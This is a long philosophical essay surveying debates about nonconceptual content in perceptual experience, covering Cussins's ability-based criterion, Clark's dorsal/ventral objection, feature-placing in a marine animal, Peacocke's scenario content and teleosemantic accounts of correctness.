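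But such contents are coarse. Every mathematical truth holds in all possible worlds, so the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 has the same content as the belief that there are infinitely many primes. Russellian contents distinguish these two beliefs, but they don't distinguish Oedipus's two thoughts.

De Sá Pereira (2015), in *Relativizing the Opposition between Content and State Nonconceptualism*, takes roughly the view that the choice between such theories is only a matter of convenience. He compares propositions to pounds and metres, which people use to classify weights and lengths. To explain how someone can see the same thing twice without realising it, a theorist should choose fine-grained contents, and then the content view is right. To explain how a child and a parent can attend to the same patch of colour in a picture book from different angles, the theorist should choose coarse contents that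 include the colour itself, and then the state view is right.

Heck also compares contents to measurements, but argues that a good scale has to match the relations among the things it measures. There are enough ordinal numbers (first, second, third and so on) to label every belief, but no natural relation between the numbers would reflect the fact that people who believe two things also tend to believe their conjunction. We measure temperature with real numbers because their order matches the order from colder to hotter. Similarly, a theory that gives thoughts structured contents can help explain why thinkers usually satisfy the generality constraint. Heck seems right about what a good scale requires, but this still allows different scales for different relations, which may be all that de Sá Pereira needs.

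If structure matters in this way, the content view can be defended without relying on which concepts a subject has. In the sentence "John loves Mary", "loves Mary" is a meaningful unit but "John loves" is not. A picture has no such privileged parts, because any piece of it depicts a piece of the scene. Heck argues that the mental maps people use to find their way about resemble pictures in this respect, and that perceptual experiences resemble the maps. A map of Edinburgh, for example, has no negation. Toribio, in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, defends inferring the kind of content a representation has from its structure. If contents are meant to explain what people do, then a difference in structure that affects what they do is relevant to the content.

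### From the state to its content

Other replies to the objection try to show that the state view leads to the content view. In 2007, José Luis Bermúdez focused on the lower left-hand cell, where an experience shares the content of a belief but does not require the subject to have the concepts. Ana can be related to a complex of concepts because she has all of them, but it is much harder to see how an infant who has none of them could be, or how this relation could explain the way a mug looks to the infant. Bermúdez calls the idea "completely mysterious" in a passage that de Sá Pereira quotes.

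Bermúdez also asks why beliefs should require concepts if perceptions don't. On the content view, the reason is that their contents differ. A defender of the state view could point to the different roles of perception and belief, but that raises the question of why only belief's role requires concepts. Sanhueza Rodríguez replies that perceptions arise when the surroundings affect a creature's senses, so the world does for perception what concepts do for belief. This helps explain how an experience can occur without concepts, but not why it presents things in one way rather than another, which a theory of content should explain.

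He also denies that the state view implies that perceptions and beliefs share a kind of content. Its defenders can stay neutral on that, and even on whether experiences have content at all, since some philosophers think that seeing is fundamentally a direct relation to objects. This neutrality frees the state view from Bermúdez's mystery, but it also means the view cannot settle whether an infant without concepts represents the mug.

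Toribio argued in 2008 that the state view entails the content view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she starts from the premise that a specification of content must be faithful to how the creature apprehends the world, which depends on its cognitive capacities. If the creature lacks the relevant concepts, a content composed of them misdescribes how it apprehends the world, so its content must be of another kind. Followers of Stalnaker reject the premise about faithfulness, at least in the sense the argument needs. Toribio replies that their coarse contents cannot explain how someone can rationally accept one thought about a person and reject another about the same person.

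Laura Duhau answered in 2014 that the explanation need not come from content. Following Fodor, she suggests that Oedipus has two mental symbols for the same woman. He accepts a mental sentence containing one symbol and rejects one containing the other, though both sentences have the same coarse content. On this account, his symbols reflect how he grasps the world, so the state view doesn't entail the content view.

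De Sá Pereira objects that people are not conscious of the form of their mental symbols, whereas problems like that of Oedipus arise at the conscious, personal level. This is too strong as it stands, because a difference nobody notices can still have noticeable effects. An office may write to a client twice because it has two files on him, even if nobody there knows about the second file. Duhau's answer works less well for the way things look. Suppose a viewer sees Mach's figure first as a tilted square and then as an upright diamond, and has a different symbol each time. The difference between the symbols doesn't specify *how* the look of the figure has changed. To specify that, one has to mention the two symmetries, which is already to describe how the experience presents the figure.

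Schmidt (2015), in *Nonconceptual Content*, thinks the earlier defences fail and offers a new one. She first changes the test so that a state is conceptual if being in it requires the subject to *exercise* all the relevant concepts, not merely to possess them. An experience might be available only to subjects who could then form a matching belief, and who therefore have the concepts, even though the concepts play no part in the experience. She finds something like this in Michael Tye's theory of consciousness.

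Her argument then depends on what contents are for. *Yes, We Can*, on the Brains Blog, summarises it with a woman called Dagmar, who believes that this cat is orange and that cats are animals, and infers that some animals are orange. Whether the premises justify her conclusion depends on which concepts she exercises and how she combines them, so a theorist has to make the contents of her beliefs as fine-grained as those concepts. With coarser contents, Mary Jane's belief that Spiderman is a superhero would seem to justify her in inferring that her neighbour Peter Parker is one, although she doesn't know that they are the same person. If experience does not require exercising concepts, the theorist has no such reason to give it contents composed of them. The theorist should base its contents on how the scene appears from the perceiver's position, and leave out, for instance, anything hidden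 from view.

This is better than an argument from possession alone, but it isn't enough by itself, because it removes one reason for attributing conceptual content to experiences without showing that they lack it. Schmidt also relies on the claim that Peacocke's contents fit the way things appear better than conceptual ones do. A conceptualist would contest that claim, and would also deny that experience occurs without the exercise of concepts.

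### What "canonically" changes

The objection is right about descriptions that merely happen to be true. The rider's ignorance of miles per hour doesn't show what kind of content her sense of speed has. But Cussins's test applies only to a description that reveals how the content presents the world, and this makes the lower left-hand cell very hard to fill. Suppose an infant's experience of a mug had the same content as an adult's belief that the mug is full. The canonical specification of that content uses the concept "full", because that is how the adult thinks of the mug. The same specification would then have to reveal how the mug looks to an infant who has no concept of being full. Bermúdez finds this situation mysterious, and Cussins's 1990 wording already excludes it.

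So Cussins's version escapes the objection, provided that a content's nature lies in how it presents the world to its subject. Someone who identifies contents with sets of worlds will reject this, and the definition gives no reason to accept it. The best reason is probably Heck's, that we attribute contents to explain what creatures do. The rider brakes when she does because of how fast she feels she is going. Crane's version can escape too, but only if he says that the perception and the belief present the same fact in different ways, rather than that they have the same content.

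The definition needs one repair. Taken literally, it says that an experience open only to creatures with the right concepts has conceptual content, even if the creature does not use them during the experience. Schmidt fixes this by replacing "must have" with "must exercise". The restriction to canonical specifications can stay. Schmidt also keeps it, and credits it to Cussins's later work. She takes it to require one concept for each element of the content, chosen to match the subject's perspective on the world.

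A more serious limitation is that the definition is negative. We can use it to say that the rider's sense of speed isn't composed of the concepts of braking distance and angle of lean, but not to say what it is composed of. Heck complains that defenders of the content view have not made clear what it means for perceptions and beliefs to have different sorts of content, and the definition alone doesn't resolve his complaint. A theorist applying it must look for a specification of how the world seems to the rider, but the definition leaves open what that specification could mention instead of the concepts she thinks with.

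## How role in perception, judgement and action fixes content

Cussins proposes specifying nonconceptual content by referring to what the subject is able to do. He takes the idea from Evans and sets it out in the third section of *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity*, using a coffee mug as his example. Someone looking at the mug sees it partly as a thing to reach for and lift. Similarly, a rider feels her speed partly in terms of how soon she must brake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the account as ability-based and places it at the personal level, so it concerns how the world seems to the whole subject.

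### What the adult can do with the mug

Most theories specify a content by mentioning whatever would make it correct. For the thought that the mug is full, which the adult at the table has, they name the mug and the property of being full. Suppose her laptop is also showing live video of her mug from a camera on the ceiling above her, but she thinks the video shows somebody else's kitchen. She might think "that mug is full" when she looks at the table and wonder whether that mug is full when she looks at the screen. A theorist who mentions only the mug and its being full will describe both contents in the same way, but they differ by Frege's test because she could rationally accept one and doubt the other.

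The difference shows in what she can do. She can reach straight for the mug on the table without working out where it is. If someone slides it away, her eyes and hand follow, and if it passes behind the teapot, she looks for it on the other side. If someone pours half the coffee into another cup, she stops judging that the mug is full, lifts it less carefully, and remembers a minute later how much is left. She can also notice the coffee going down in the mug on the screen, but she doesn't know which way to reach for that mug.

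Cussins mentions the abilities to grasp a mug or otherwise locate it, to track it through space and time, and to respond selectively, in judgement, action and memory, to changes in its features. He claims that the cognitive significance of the content consists in the subject having such abilities available in experience, and that a theorist can capture this significance only by referring to them.

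The criterion also explains what makes a specification canonical, which the definition of nonconceptual content left out. If how the mug looks to the adult is largely a matter of what she is in a position to do about it, then a specification that refers to her abilities can be canonical, and she can see the mug without having the theorist's concepts of tracking and selective sensitivity.

### The realm of reference and the realm of embodiment

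Cussins uses the term "realm of reference" for whatever determines whether a content is correct. In this case it includes the mug, the coffee, the table and the mug's being on the table. His "realm of embodiment" includes everything that enables the adult to grasp the content, such as her skill in handling mugs and the mechanisms that pick up and store information about this mug's weight, colour and position.

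Whether "there is a mug on the table" is true depends only on the first realm. If the adult falls asleep or has her arm in plaster, the mug is still on the table. The sentence would be true even if nobody had ever had the thought it expresses.

Cussins rejects the assumption that to specify a content is to state the conditions under which it is true. Without that assumption, abilities can specify the content of an adult's thought that there is a mug on the table, even though it might seem to follow that a sprained wrist has some bearing on whether the mug is there. The mug and the table determine whether she is right, while her abilities determine what difference the content makes to her. The same thing can play both roles. When she thinks about her own left hand, the hand is both what she is thinking about and part of what enables her to reach for things, but only its role as the object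 of her thought affects whether the thought is true. This leaves open whether a content specified purely through abilities needs correctness conditions at all.

### Knowing how

The abilities that specify a content must be available to the subject as what Cussins calls experience-based knowing-how. His example is his own knowledge of how to raise his left hand to a point several inches above his right ear. He can do it at once, he knows that he can, and he can go through the stages in imagination. The adult's pupils contract when sunlight flashes off the mug, and the lenses of her eyes change shape to bring it into focus, but she has no idea how to do either, so these abilities can't specify a content. A theorist who tries to put experience-based knowing-how into words ends up with clumsy ones, such as that the mug looks "drinkable-from". Cussins expects this, since the theorist is translating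 from experience into language.

Wauph, though a sympathetic reader, overlooks this condition in *Non-Conceptual Content* in suggesting that someone ignorant of neuroscience might have a nonconceptual content best defined in terms of neuronal activity. Neuronal activity may well explain how the adult reaches for the mug, but producing it isn't something she knows how to do, so by Cussins's criterion it cannot specify how the mug looks to her.

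A person can also receive information without gaining any know-how. Grush, in *Skill and Spatial Content*, compares reading one's heart rate from a digital display with feeling the pulse in one's neck. The display gives the number of beats per minute more accurately, but only someone who feels the pulse can wave a hand in time with it. Similarly, a person might measure that a sound reached her left ear before her right, and infer that it came from the left, without hearing it as coming from there. On the theory Grush draws from Evans, an experience has spatial content only if it cues the right skills, meaning that the subject could use them immediately and without inference. She doesn't have to use them, so someone whose eyes and body are temporarily paralysed can still see a red light as being up there, provided she has the skill of turning toward such things.

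Cussins denies in a footnote that the content simply is the set of abilities. A theorist can specify a nonconceptual content by referring to abilities even though the content is not an ability, just as she can specify the thought that the mug is full by referring to the mug even though the thought is not a mug. Cussins has a good reason to insist on this, because a sleeping adult still has the ability to pick up mugs, though no mug looks any way to her. The sensorimotor theory of perception, which Kevin O'Regan, Alva Noë and Erik Myin developed later, goes further and, as *Knowing What?* describes it, identifies visual experience with a kind of embodied know-how.

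### Verificationism, two components and behaviourism

Verificationists explain what a statement means by how someone could find out whether it is true. If nobody could ever discover whether a clay cup stood on this spot at noon 3,000 years ago, a strict verificationist will find it hard to say that there is a fact of the matter. Cussins objects that such theories treat a description of human capacities as a description of the world, so that the limits of those capacities become limits of the world. His own specifications don't state any truth conditions, so one can accept them and still be a realist about the cup.

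Two-component theories divide content into a part that concerns reference and truth and a part that concerns psychological role, and explain each independently. Suppose someone swaps the adult's mug for an exact duplicate while she blinks. On such a theory, her next thought may have the same role as before but a different reference. Cussins instead follows Frege in holding that cognitive significance determines reference. If there are two matching mugs on the table and the adult is following the left one with her eyes, that is plausibly why she is thinking of that one.

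However, the phrase "the ability to track the mug" already mentions the mug, so naturally it picks out the mug. A more informative account would first describe the abilities without mentioning the mug, then explain why they amount to dealing with that particular object. Cussins accepts that he has to show how abilities can indirectly specify what a content refers to. He also concedes that the abilities in the example would not be enough on their own. An animal with no other contentful capacities would be aware of how to move in response to local changes, but not of a mug that exists independently of it.

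Cussins's criterion differs from behaviourism, which identifies a mental state with a disposition to behave in certain ways, though the two can sound similar. Suppose a blindfolded man has an implant that moves his hand to any mug within reach and adjusts his grip as the mug moves. He feels his arm move, but he doesn't know where it is going until it arrives. He is disposed to behave toward mugs in many of the ways a sighted person is, so a behaviourist may have to conclude that he sees them. Cussins can deny this because the man's skill is not available to him in experience. The criterion also mentions judgement and memory, which a behaviourist would have to explain in terms of behaviour before using them.

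### Too many abilities

An adult can do many things with a mug, such as reach for it with either hand, point at it or use it as a paperweight. If all these abilities help to fix the content of her perception, then the mug should look different to her after she sprains her wrist, and two people with different skills could never see it in the same way. If only some of them do, there has to be a principle for choosing which.

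Evans knew about part of this problem. In a passage that Kelly quotes, he says that the appropriate behaviour toward a sound at a given position is "indefinitely various" if we describe it in terms of muscles. The movements are united by all being directed at one place. This answer is reasonable, but it requires mentioning the place, which belongs to the realm of reference. So we may be unable to specify the content in terms of abilities without also mentioning the things the content is about.

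*Egocentric Spatial Representation in Action and Perception* (Briscoe 2009) gives a version that doesn't depend on particular limbs. On this account, seeing where the mug is means having a practical understanding of which way one would have reason to move, point or turn if one intended to do so toward the mug. A sprained wrist leaves that understanding intact. The account also fits Peacocke's example of someone who looks at Buckingham Palace first with head and body facing it, then with the head still facing it but the body turned to the right. The view is the same both times, but the Palace is straight ahead only the first time, and that affects which way the person would have to set off to reach it.

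Evans also argued that abilities and content can't be completely independent. He thought it makes no sense to suppose that two people hear a sound as coming from the same direction, but one is disposed to look for its source on the left and the other on the right. He therefore took hearing a direction to be partly a readiness to act.

Evans's argument is compatible with optic ataxia, a disorder that follows damage to the upper part of the parietal lobe. People with the disorder can recognise objects and see normally at the centre of vision, but they may miss an object by a few centimetres when they reach for it, especially if it is off to one side. Perhaps they see exactly where the object is but can't use what they see to reach it accurately. They can still judge where it is and look at it, though, and Evans's argument requires only that they keep some ways of acting on what they see. The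 trouble may also lie partly in their sense of where the hand is, since Briscoe and Schwenkler (2015), in *Conscious Vision in Action*, cite an experiment in which such patients made large errors when they pointed in the dark with one hand to the other.

The criterion probably picks out a range of similar contents rather than a single one. Peacocke's point-by-point method is more precise, but this is an advantage only if experience is equally precise. The experience of seeing a mug at the edge of one's vision surely isn't.

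### Clark's objection

A more damaging possibility is that the experience of seeing a mug has little to do with the ability to pick it up. Clark (2001), in *Visual experience and motor action*, argues that philosophers have relied on what he calls the Assumption of Experience-Based Control, which holds that conscious vision presents the world in fine detail, that this detail makes it especially suitable for guiding precise movements, and that people typically use it for that purpose. He thinks any account that fixes the content of experience by direct links with action depends on this assumption. Kozuch, in *Dislocation, not dissociation*, names Cussins among the philosophers who have held that visual experience guides skilled action.

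Clark relies on the neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, who distinguish two pathways in the visual brain. In their view, a lower or "ventral" pathway produces conscious vision, and an upper or "dorsal" pathway guides movement without consciousness. For example, they think the image by which we recognise a coffee cup is not the one that guides the hand to it, even though the two seem obviously the same.

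Their best-known evidence comes from DF, a patient whose ventral pathway was damaged by carbon monoxide. She sees colours and textures but can hardly see shapes. She can't say how a slot is oriented, but she can post a card through it almost as well as anyone else. She can also step over obstacles whose height she can't estimate. In this respect she is a little like the man with the implant.

Evidence also comes from people with undamaged brains. In a 1995 experiment by Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale, people looked at two thin disks on a table, one surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones, an arrangement that makes disks of equal size look unequal. The participants chose which disk to pick up according to how large the disks looked, but the illusion had much less effect on how far they opened their fingers to grasp one. Kozuch notes that these results are controversial,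 but that researchers have obtained similar ones with several other illusions.

The disks are a problem for any criterion that gives equal weight to every ability. If grip width specified how large a disk looks, each disk would look roughly its actual size, and there would be hardly any illusion. The condition of availability in experience seems to give the right result. The participants chose a disk by how it looked to them, but a process they had no access to may have set their grip width. Likewise, DF's skill at posting cards does not show that she experiences the slot's orientation, because that orientation is not available to her when she considers how to act. Clark's evidence is therefore a good reason to keep the condition, though it casts doubt on how many abilities satisfy it.

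Some philosophers reply that the missing content is in experience after all. Morgan Wallhagen argues that DF must experience shapes, since she sees coloured regions, which have boundaries, but that she can't apply the concepts she would need to report them. Clark answers, borrowing from Evans, that content is conscious only if the agent could use it in reasoning and deliberate action. Kozuch finds this answer inadequate but agrees with Clark about control, because the brain areas that produce conscious vision appear to be distinct from those that directly drive movement.

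Briscoe and Schwenkler accept that vision often guides movement unconsciously. In one experiment, people reaching for a lit rod had to call out if the light jumped to another one, and some were already lifting the second rod by the time they called. But Briscoe and Schwenkler argue that conscious vision helps to guide actions that are difficult, delicate or unfamiliar. DF has trouble finding where to grip an X-shaped object and posting a T-shaped one through a T-shaped slot. Even her success with simple tasks may depend on an unusual method, since she does worse when she uses only one eye, while other people manage fairly well with one eye.

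Briscoe has a reply that doesn't depend on how these disputes are resolved. Evans claims that nobody can see where a thing is without some grasp of how to act in relation to it. This doesn't imply that conscious vision guides all, or even most, such actions. A person walking down a crowded street while talking to a friend may avoid other pedestrians by unconscious vision, but she can see where they are only because she has a practical sense of how she could move toward or around them.

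This protects Evans better than it protects Cussins, who requires knowledge of how to act to be based on experience. If Milner and Goodale are right, the adult's experience doesn't give her the exact angle of her wrist or the distance between her fingers, and the theorist should leave such details out. But they allow that conscious vision helps people to choose a target and a type of action, and Clark's *What reaching teaches* describes the role of experience in much the same terms. The adult can still know from experience that the mug is there to take, that the handle is the best place to hold it, and that she should be careful because it is full. The evidence also doesn't rule out her ability to judge that the coffee is going down or to remember it afterwards. A modified criterion can keep all this, though it makes seeing a mug as graspable less like having the skill of grasping it.

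### Whether the criterion presupposes experience

Cussins specifies the content of an experience by abilities that are available in experience. This would be circular if he were trying to explain what it is to have an experience. But he aims to explain thought in terms of experience, unlike the tradition since Frege, so he can take experience as his starting point. His criterion is meant to determine what an experience presents, and it can do this without explaining why there is any experience.

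This makes the criterion hard to apply to the infant and the robot. Both can follow a mug and adjust their grasp, but we must first know whether they have experiences in which these abilities are available to them. Evans doesn't help much, since he seems to have thought that perceptual information is unconscious until a subject with concepts thinks about it, whereas Cussins's account requires experience before there are concepts.

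Another version of the worry is that the adult may be able to reach for the mug because she already sees where it is, in which case the spatial content explains her ability and cannot be fixed by it. Grush considers this through an imaginary man called Hugh, who has worn special goggles since birth. The goggles show him moving coloured shapes, but nothing he does changes what he sees, and his eye muscles are paralysed. He has therefore never learned to track or reach for anything by sight. Grush thinks that Hugh might see colours without seeing them as arranged in space at all, though it is tempting to say that he would still see shapes laid out on something like a flat screen.

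This is very hard to imagine, and Grush tries to explain why by comparing Hugh with Toni, a blind woman who has used a sonic guide all her life. The guide sends out an inaudible tone and turns the echoes into audible notes, which are higher for more distant objects and louder for stronger echoes. When Toni hears middle C at 35 decibels, she hears an object of a certain size at a certain distance, and she could turn to face it or hit it with a dart. Most of us would hear only a note. Toni might be unable to imagine hearing that note without hearing it as over there, but she would be wrong to conclude that nobody could, and we may be making the same mistake about colours.

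The comparison shows that skills can give spatial content to sounds that would otherwise lack it, but it doesn't show that sight has no spatial content until skills supply it. The layout of the images on Hugh's retinas doesn't show that he sees things as laid out in space either, because a representation of a square need not itself be square. If he does see a blue square above a red one, abilities to act can't fix all the spatial content of vision, though they might still fix where things look to be relative to the perceiver's body.

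## Whether content needs conditions of truth or correctness

Cussins holds that when an adult looks at a mug, her abilities to reach for it and follow it determine how it looks to her, while the mug itself determines whether she is right or wrong. But he also thinks that a much simpler creature could have states that present the world without being correct or incorrect.

This sounds impossible, and Cussins explains why. A content presents the world, which means presenting it as being some way. The content is true if the world is that way and false otherwise. So a state that could never be false seems to present nothing. According to Wauph, the philosopher Colin McGinn accepts this conclusion for representation in general. In McGinn's view, a representation that makes no claim to truth cannot misrepresent anything and therefore has no meaning.

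Accepting the conclusion creates a problem for anyone who hopes to explain how creatures come to have thoughts. Cussins follows Frege in taking thoughts to be the things that can be true or false. If the simplest contents already have truth conditions, a theorist who starts from them has assumed much of what needed explaining. Hutto's *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* (1998) develops this into a dilemma. If a theorist relies on truth and reference to say what the simplest contents are, those contents can't be used to explain where truth and reference come from. Without truth and reference, the theorist has to show that correctness conditions still apply, because otherwise it is doubtful that the states have content at all.

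### Placing features

Cussins's answer starts from an idea of the philosopher P. F. Strawson. In the sentence "John is bald", one part picks out a person and the other ascribes a property to him, and the sentence is true if he has that property. Strawson noticed that other sentences, such as "it is snowing" and "jam here", indicate that a feature is present without picking out anything that has it. He called these feature-placing sentences.

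One test is whether it makes sense to count. We can ask how many rabbits are in the garden, because anyone who understands the word "rabbit" has some idea of where one rabbit stops and the next begins. To count jam or rain, we have to add a unit, such as pots of jam or rainstorms. Understanding "rabbit" also involves some idea of what would make this the same rabbit as yesterday's, which understanding "jam" does not. Philosophers call anything that one could identify and meet again a particular, whether it is a chair or a tropical storm.

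Placing a feature seems to require less than thinking about particulars. Strawson imagines children playing a game in which they respond whenever there is cat about, or a sign that there has been or will be, without thinking of any particular cat. Presumably they would respond the same way whether one cat came back or a different cat appeared. A child who can think about particular cats must also be able to recognise that there is cat around, but a child could have the second ability without the first.

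### The marine animal

Cussins then imagines an animal that has experience but can only place features. It floats in the sea, can move only forwards or backwards, and registers whether the water in front of it and behind it is warm or cold, and bubbly or clear. The table lists the eight sentences needed to describe everything it registers, with the movement each might prompt, assuming the animal does best in warm, bubbly water.

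| Feature | In front | Behind |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Warm in front": forwards | "Warm behind": backwards |
| Cold | "Cold in front": backwards | "Cold behind": forwards |
| Bubbly | "Bubbly in front": forwards | "Bubbly behind": backwards |
| Clear | "Clear in front": backwards | "Clear behind": forwards |

The animal has no language, so these are the theorist's sentences. The animal "assents" to one when its experience registers the feature it mentions in the direction it gives. The words "in front" and "behind" get all their significance from the two movements, and don't name places that the animal could leave and return to. If a current turns the animal round, it may register "warm behind", but it cannot register that this is the warm water that used to be in front.

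Cussins calls the conditions in which the animal will assent to a sentence its assent conditions. A theorist can state them in sentences that are true or false, for example that the animal assents to "warm in front" when the water just ahead is above 20 degrees. Cussins holds that this doesn't make the animal's own state true or false, because a semantic theory should attribute to the users of a language no more than they understand in using it. The animal has no idea of a place, or of warm water that exists when it isn't registering any, so truth plays no part in what it understands.

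One might object that people say "it is raining" to state a fact about whether it is raining somewhere, and that there usually is such a fact. Cussins agrees that people often use the sentence this way, but then it has a hidden subject, the place, and works much like "John is bald". When someone uses it only to place a feature, the word "here" indicates roughly where the rain is, much as a sweep of the hand might.

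Cussins compares all of the marine animal's experience to watching glitter that someone has thrown into the air, with nothing behind it to judge positions by. We could wave a hand at the glitter, but we could pick out a location only by means of the fragments in it. If we had picked out locations this way, we would have to say that they ceased to exist as the glitter fell, so Cussins thinks it is better to say that we never picked out any. The animal also cannot distinguish what the world contributes to its experience from what it contributes itself, so Cussins puts the word "subject" in quotation marks when he applies it to such a creature.

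### Wet here and wet not here

Cussins gives a separate argument from contradiction. If a sentence has truth conditions, it also has conditions in which it is false. Given the right grammar, joining it to a sentence that is true in exactly those conditions should then produce a contradiction. But suppose someone who can only place features is looking at a lawn after a light shower. They may assent to "wet here" because some patches of grass are wet, and to "wet not here" because others are dry. So "wet here and wet not here" is not a contradiction. It would be one if both uses of "here" picked out the same spot, but a feature-placing language cannot pick out a spot.

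Evans had described what such a language lacks. He asked how an interpreter of an unknown language could tell whether speakers who combine two words are using one to describe what the other picks out. Suppose the words seem to mean "white" and "rabbit". If the speakers are only placing features, they should assent to "white rabbit" wherever whiteness and rabbit overlap. The interpreter shows them several brown rabbits huddled so that their white tails form a white patch as big as a rabbit. If the speakers dissent, they must care about how the whiteness is distributed over a single animal. Likewise, one stain is enough for a "bloodstained rabbit", but a "not-bloodstained rabbit" must have no blood anywhere on its visible surface. The rabbit's boundary marks out a region to which exactly one of these descriptions applies, and this makes contradiction possible.

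This account convincingly explains what it takes to ascribe a property to a thing, but it is less clear whether it explains anything about truth. Evans himself wrote of truth conditions in several places. When Cussins quoted him, he changed the phrase to "assent conditions", on the grounds that Evans was speaking as a theorist.

The argument from contradiction also has a gap. "Some of the grass is wet" and "some of the grass is not wet" don't contradict each other, but each is true or false. "Wet here" could similarly be true whenever there is some wetness around. Its negation would then be "there is no wetness around", not "wet not here". Cussins could reply that nobody who merely places features can register the absence of wetness throughout an area, since an area has a boundary. That may be right, but a sentence can have truth conditions in a language that has no way to deny it. If a ship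 carried a signal flag for "fire on board" but none for "no fire on board", a captain who raised the flag by mistake would still have signalled something false. The captain has concepts, so the example doesn't show that the marine animal's states can be false, but it does show that an inability to form contradictions isn't enough to rule that out.

Cussins's case therefore rests mostly on what the animal understands. Wauph defends him on similar grounds, arguing that having a simple content doesn't involve identifying an object and then making a claim about it, and that the subject isn't aware that the experience might be false. Both points are plausible for the marine animal, but it can be wrong without being aware that it could be. Suppose a chemical in a patch of cold water stimulates the animal's warmth sensors, much as chillies make a mouth feel hot. The animal registers "warm in front"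 and swims forwards into water that may kill it. Assent conditions are the conditions in which the animal *will* assent, and these include the presence of the chemical. So by that standard, registering warmth was not a mistake.

Cussins can still say that the movement failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that success, rather than truth, governs these simple states. But something has to determine what counts as success for the animal, and its experience of warmth and bubbles doesn't seem to.

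### Filling the space around the perceiver

Peacocke includes correctness from the start. In his 2001 paper, Peacocke limits the discussion to content that one can evaluate as correct or incorrect. His method for specifying such content, which he set out in 1992, goes as follows:

1. Choose an origin and axes in the perceiver's body, for example at the centre of the chest with axes for front and back, left and right, and up and down.
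2. For each point that the perceiver can just tell apart from its neighbours, state whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, solidity, hue, brightness and saturation.
3. Take the set S of all the ways of filling the space around the perceiver that have these values at these points.

This set, S, gives what Peacocke calls the scenario content of the experience. The experience is correct if and only if the way the space is actually filled is a member of S.

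Suppose an infant sees a white mug half a metre ahead. Every filling in S has a curved white surface at that distance. Some have a spoon behind the mug, where the infant can't see it, and others don't. If the "mug" is a flat picture on a screen, the actual filling is not in S and the experience is incorrect. An experience at the edge of vision leaves the exact shade open, so it fits a larger set of fillings.

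The method is useful here because it provides correctness conditions without subjects and predicates. The infant doesn't have to pick out the mug and ascribe whiteness to it. Even the marine animal could be given a crude scenario, the set of all temperature distributions around its body that include some warmth ahead. Its response to the chemical would then be an error, because the actual distribution is not in the set. Peacocke would not have described the animal this way in the early 1990s, because he then thought genuine spatial content required some concepts. According to Hutto, Peacocke treated Cussins's contents as a different kind, which come before objectivity and lack correctness conditions.

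Peacocke also wants experiences with scenario content to help explain what it takes to have an observational concept such as "square". Scenarios may be less suited to this task. Castellano (2018), in *Non-conceptualism, observational concepts, and the given*, objects that an experience with scenario content cannot present the perceiver with the circumstances in which such a concept applies. Mach's figure gave Peacocke his own reason to think that scenarios are not enough.

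### Squares, diamonds and nine dots

Mach's figure fills the same space whether it looks like a tilted square or an upright diamond, so the two experiences have the same scenario content. To capture the difference between them, Peacocke added a second layer called proto-propositional content, which consists of objects, properties and relations rather than concepts. Here it includes the symmetry the viewer perceives, which is about the bisectors of the sides when the figure looks like a square and about the bisectors of the angles when it looks like a diamond.

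Peacocke later made the point in terms of the ways an experience presents a property, and extended it to hearing. If a pianist plays middle C together with the F sharp above it, a listener may hear the interval as an augmented fourth or as a diminished fifth, depending on the scale in which they hear the upper note. They don't need to know any music theory to hear it either way. He distinguishes such ways from the way someone thinks of next Thursday "with trepidation". The trepidation doesn't affect which day the person is thinking about, whereas the way someone perceives a shape helps determine which shape the experience represents, and so when the experience is correct.

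Tye, in *Nonconceptual Content, Richness, and Fineness of Grain*, thinks there is no need for ways of presenting a property, because experiencing a figure as a square and experiencing it as a diamond represent different properties. The figure also looks tilted, with a sloping base, when it looks square, and upright when it looks like a diamond. Tye compares this with the difference between seeing and feeling that something is square. Both experiences represent the same shape, but sight also represents the object's colour and distance, while touch represents its temperature and gives more detail about its solidity.

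Peacocke objected that a figure in a pattern of floor tiles can look square without looking tilted, and that psychologists explain such cases by symmetry. Tye replied that the explanations by tilt and by symmetry are compatible. A square looks tilted because it looks symmetrical about a slanting line, and a floor tile that looks square must look symmetrical about a line that runs in some direction relative to the viewer. Alex Byrne suggested a harder case to Tye, in which nine dots look first like three rows of three and then like three columns of three, although any pattern with one arrangement also has the other. Tye answered that the dots first look divided into three rows and then into three columns, which are different properties because a pattern with three rows can have four columns.

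Tye's proposal is fairly close to Peacocke's original second layer, which also consisted of properties. However, Mach's figure raises a problem for anyone who wants to explain content by correctness conditions alone. Anything exactly square is symmetrical about the bisectors of its sides and about the bisectors of its angles. So if an experience presents the exact shape, the whole experience is correct in the same circumstances whether the figure looks like a square or a diamond. A theorist can still separate the parts of the content, since a slightly elongated rectangle has the first symmetry but not the second. The example supports Cussins's distinction between cognitive significance and correctness, but not his further claim that the first can exist without the second.

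Neither scenarios nor lists of properties explain why an experience has one correctness condition rather than another. David Chalmers imagines a world in which everything is ten times as long in one direction as it is here. When its inhabitants look at long, thin rectangles, they have the kind of experience we have when we see a square. If an experience represents whatever normally causes it, they see the rectangles correctly. Tye thinks they are under an illusion, because if they felt a rectangle's sides, they would notice that the lengths differ, and touch would correct their vision. To settle such a case, we need to know what makes one possible cause of an experience the right one.

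### What a state is for

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that answer this question by appealing to function. Ruth Millikan's version, developed from 1984, relies on a device's "proper function", which is roughly the effect of its predecessors that explains why devices of that kind survived and spread. This need not be what the device usually does, because the proper function of a sperm is to reach an egg and hardly any do. A proper function therefore sets a standard that a device can fail to meet, which mere assent conditions do not.

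Her standard example is the dance with which a honeybee directs other bees to nectar. Hutto lists three conditions that the dance meets. It is adapted to a feature of the world, here the location of the nectar; a mathematical rule connects the dance to that location; and the dance has the function of guiding a "consumer", here the watching bees, in carrying out the consumer's own functions. A particular dance may point in a direction no bee has pointed before, but it still has the function of sending the watching bees there. Similarly, a photocopier has the general function of copying whatever is on the glass, so when a particular letter is on the glass, it has the function of copying that letter. If there is no nectar where the dance points, the dance is incorrect.

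The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same approach to early vision, where a stage that evolved to find edges makes an error if it responds to a contrast in brightness that isn't an edge. This approach also implies that the marine animal was wrong about the chemical, at least if its sensors evolved because they led its ancestors to warm water.

In Shea's version, learning as well as natural selection can give a mechanism its function. In 2014, Shea used a similar framework to argue that some nonconceptual states represent other representations. The brain produces signals that register how much a reward exceeds or falls short of what the creature expected, and Shea argued that these signals represent something about the creature's own expectations. Carruthers was sympathetic but disagreed, and suggested that a creature's evaluations of its own mental effort are a better candidate.

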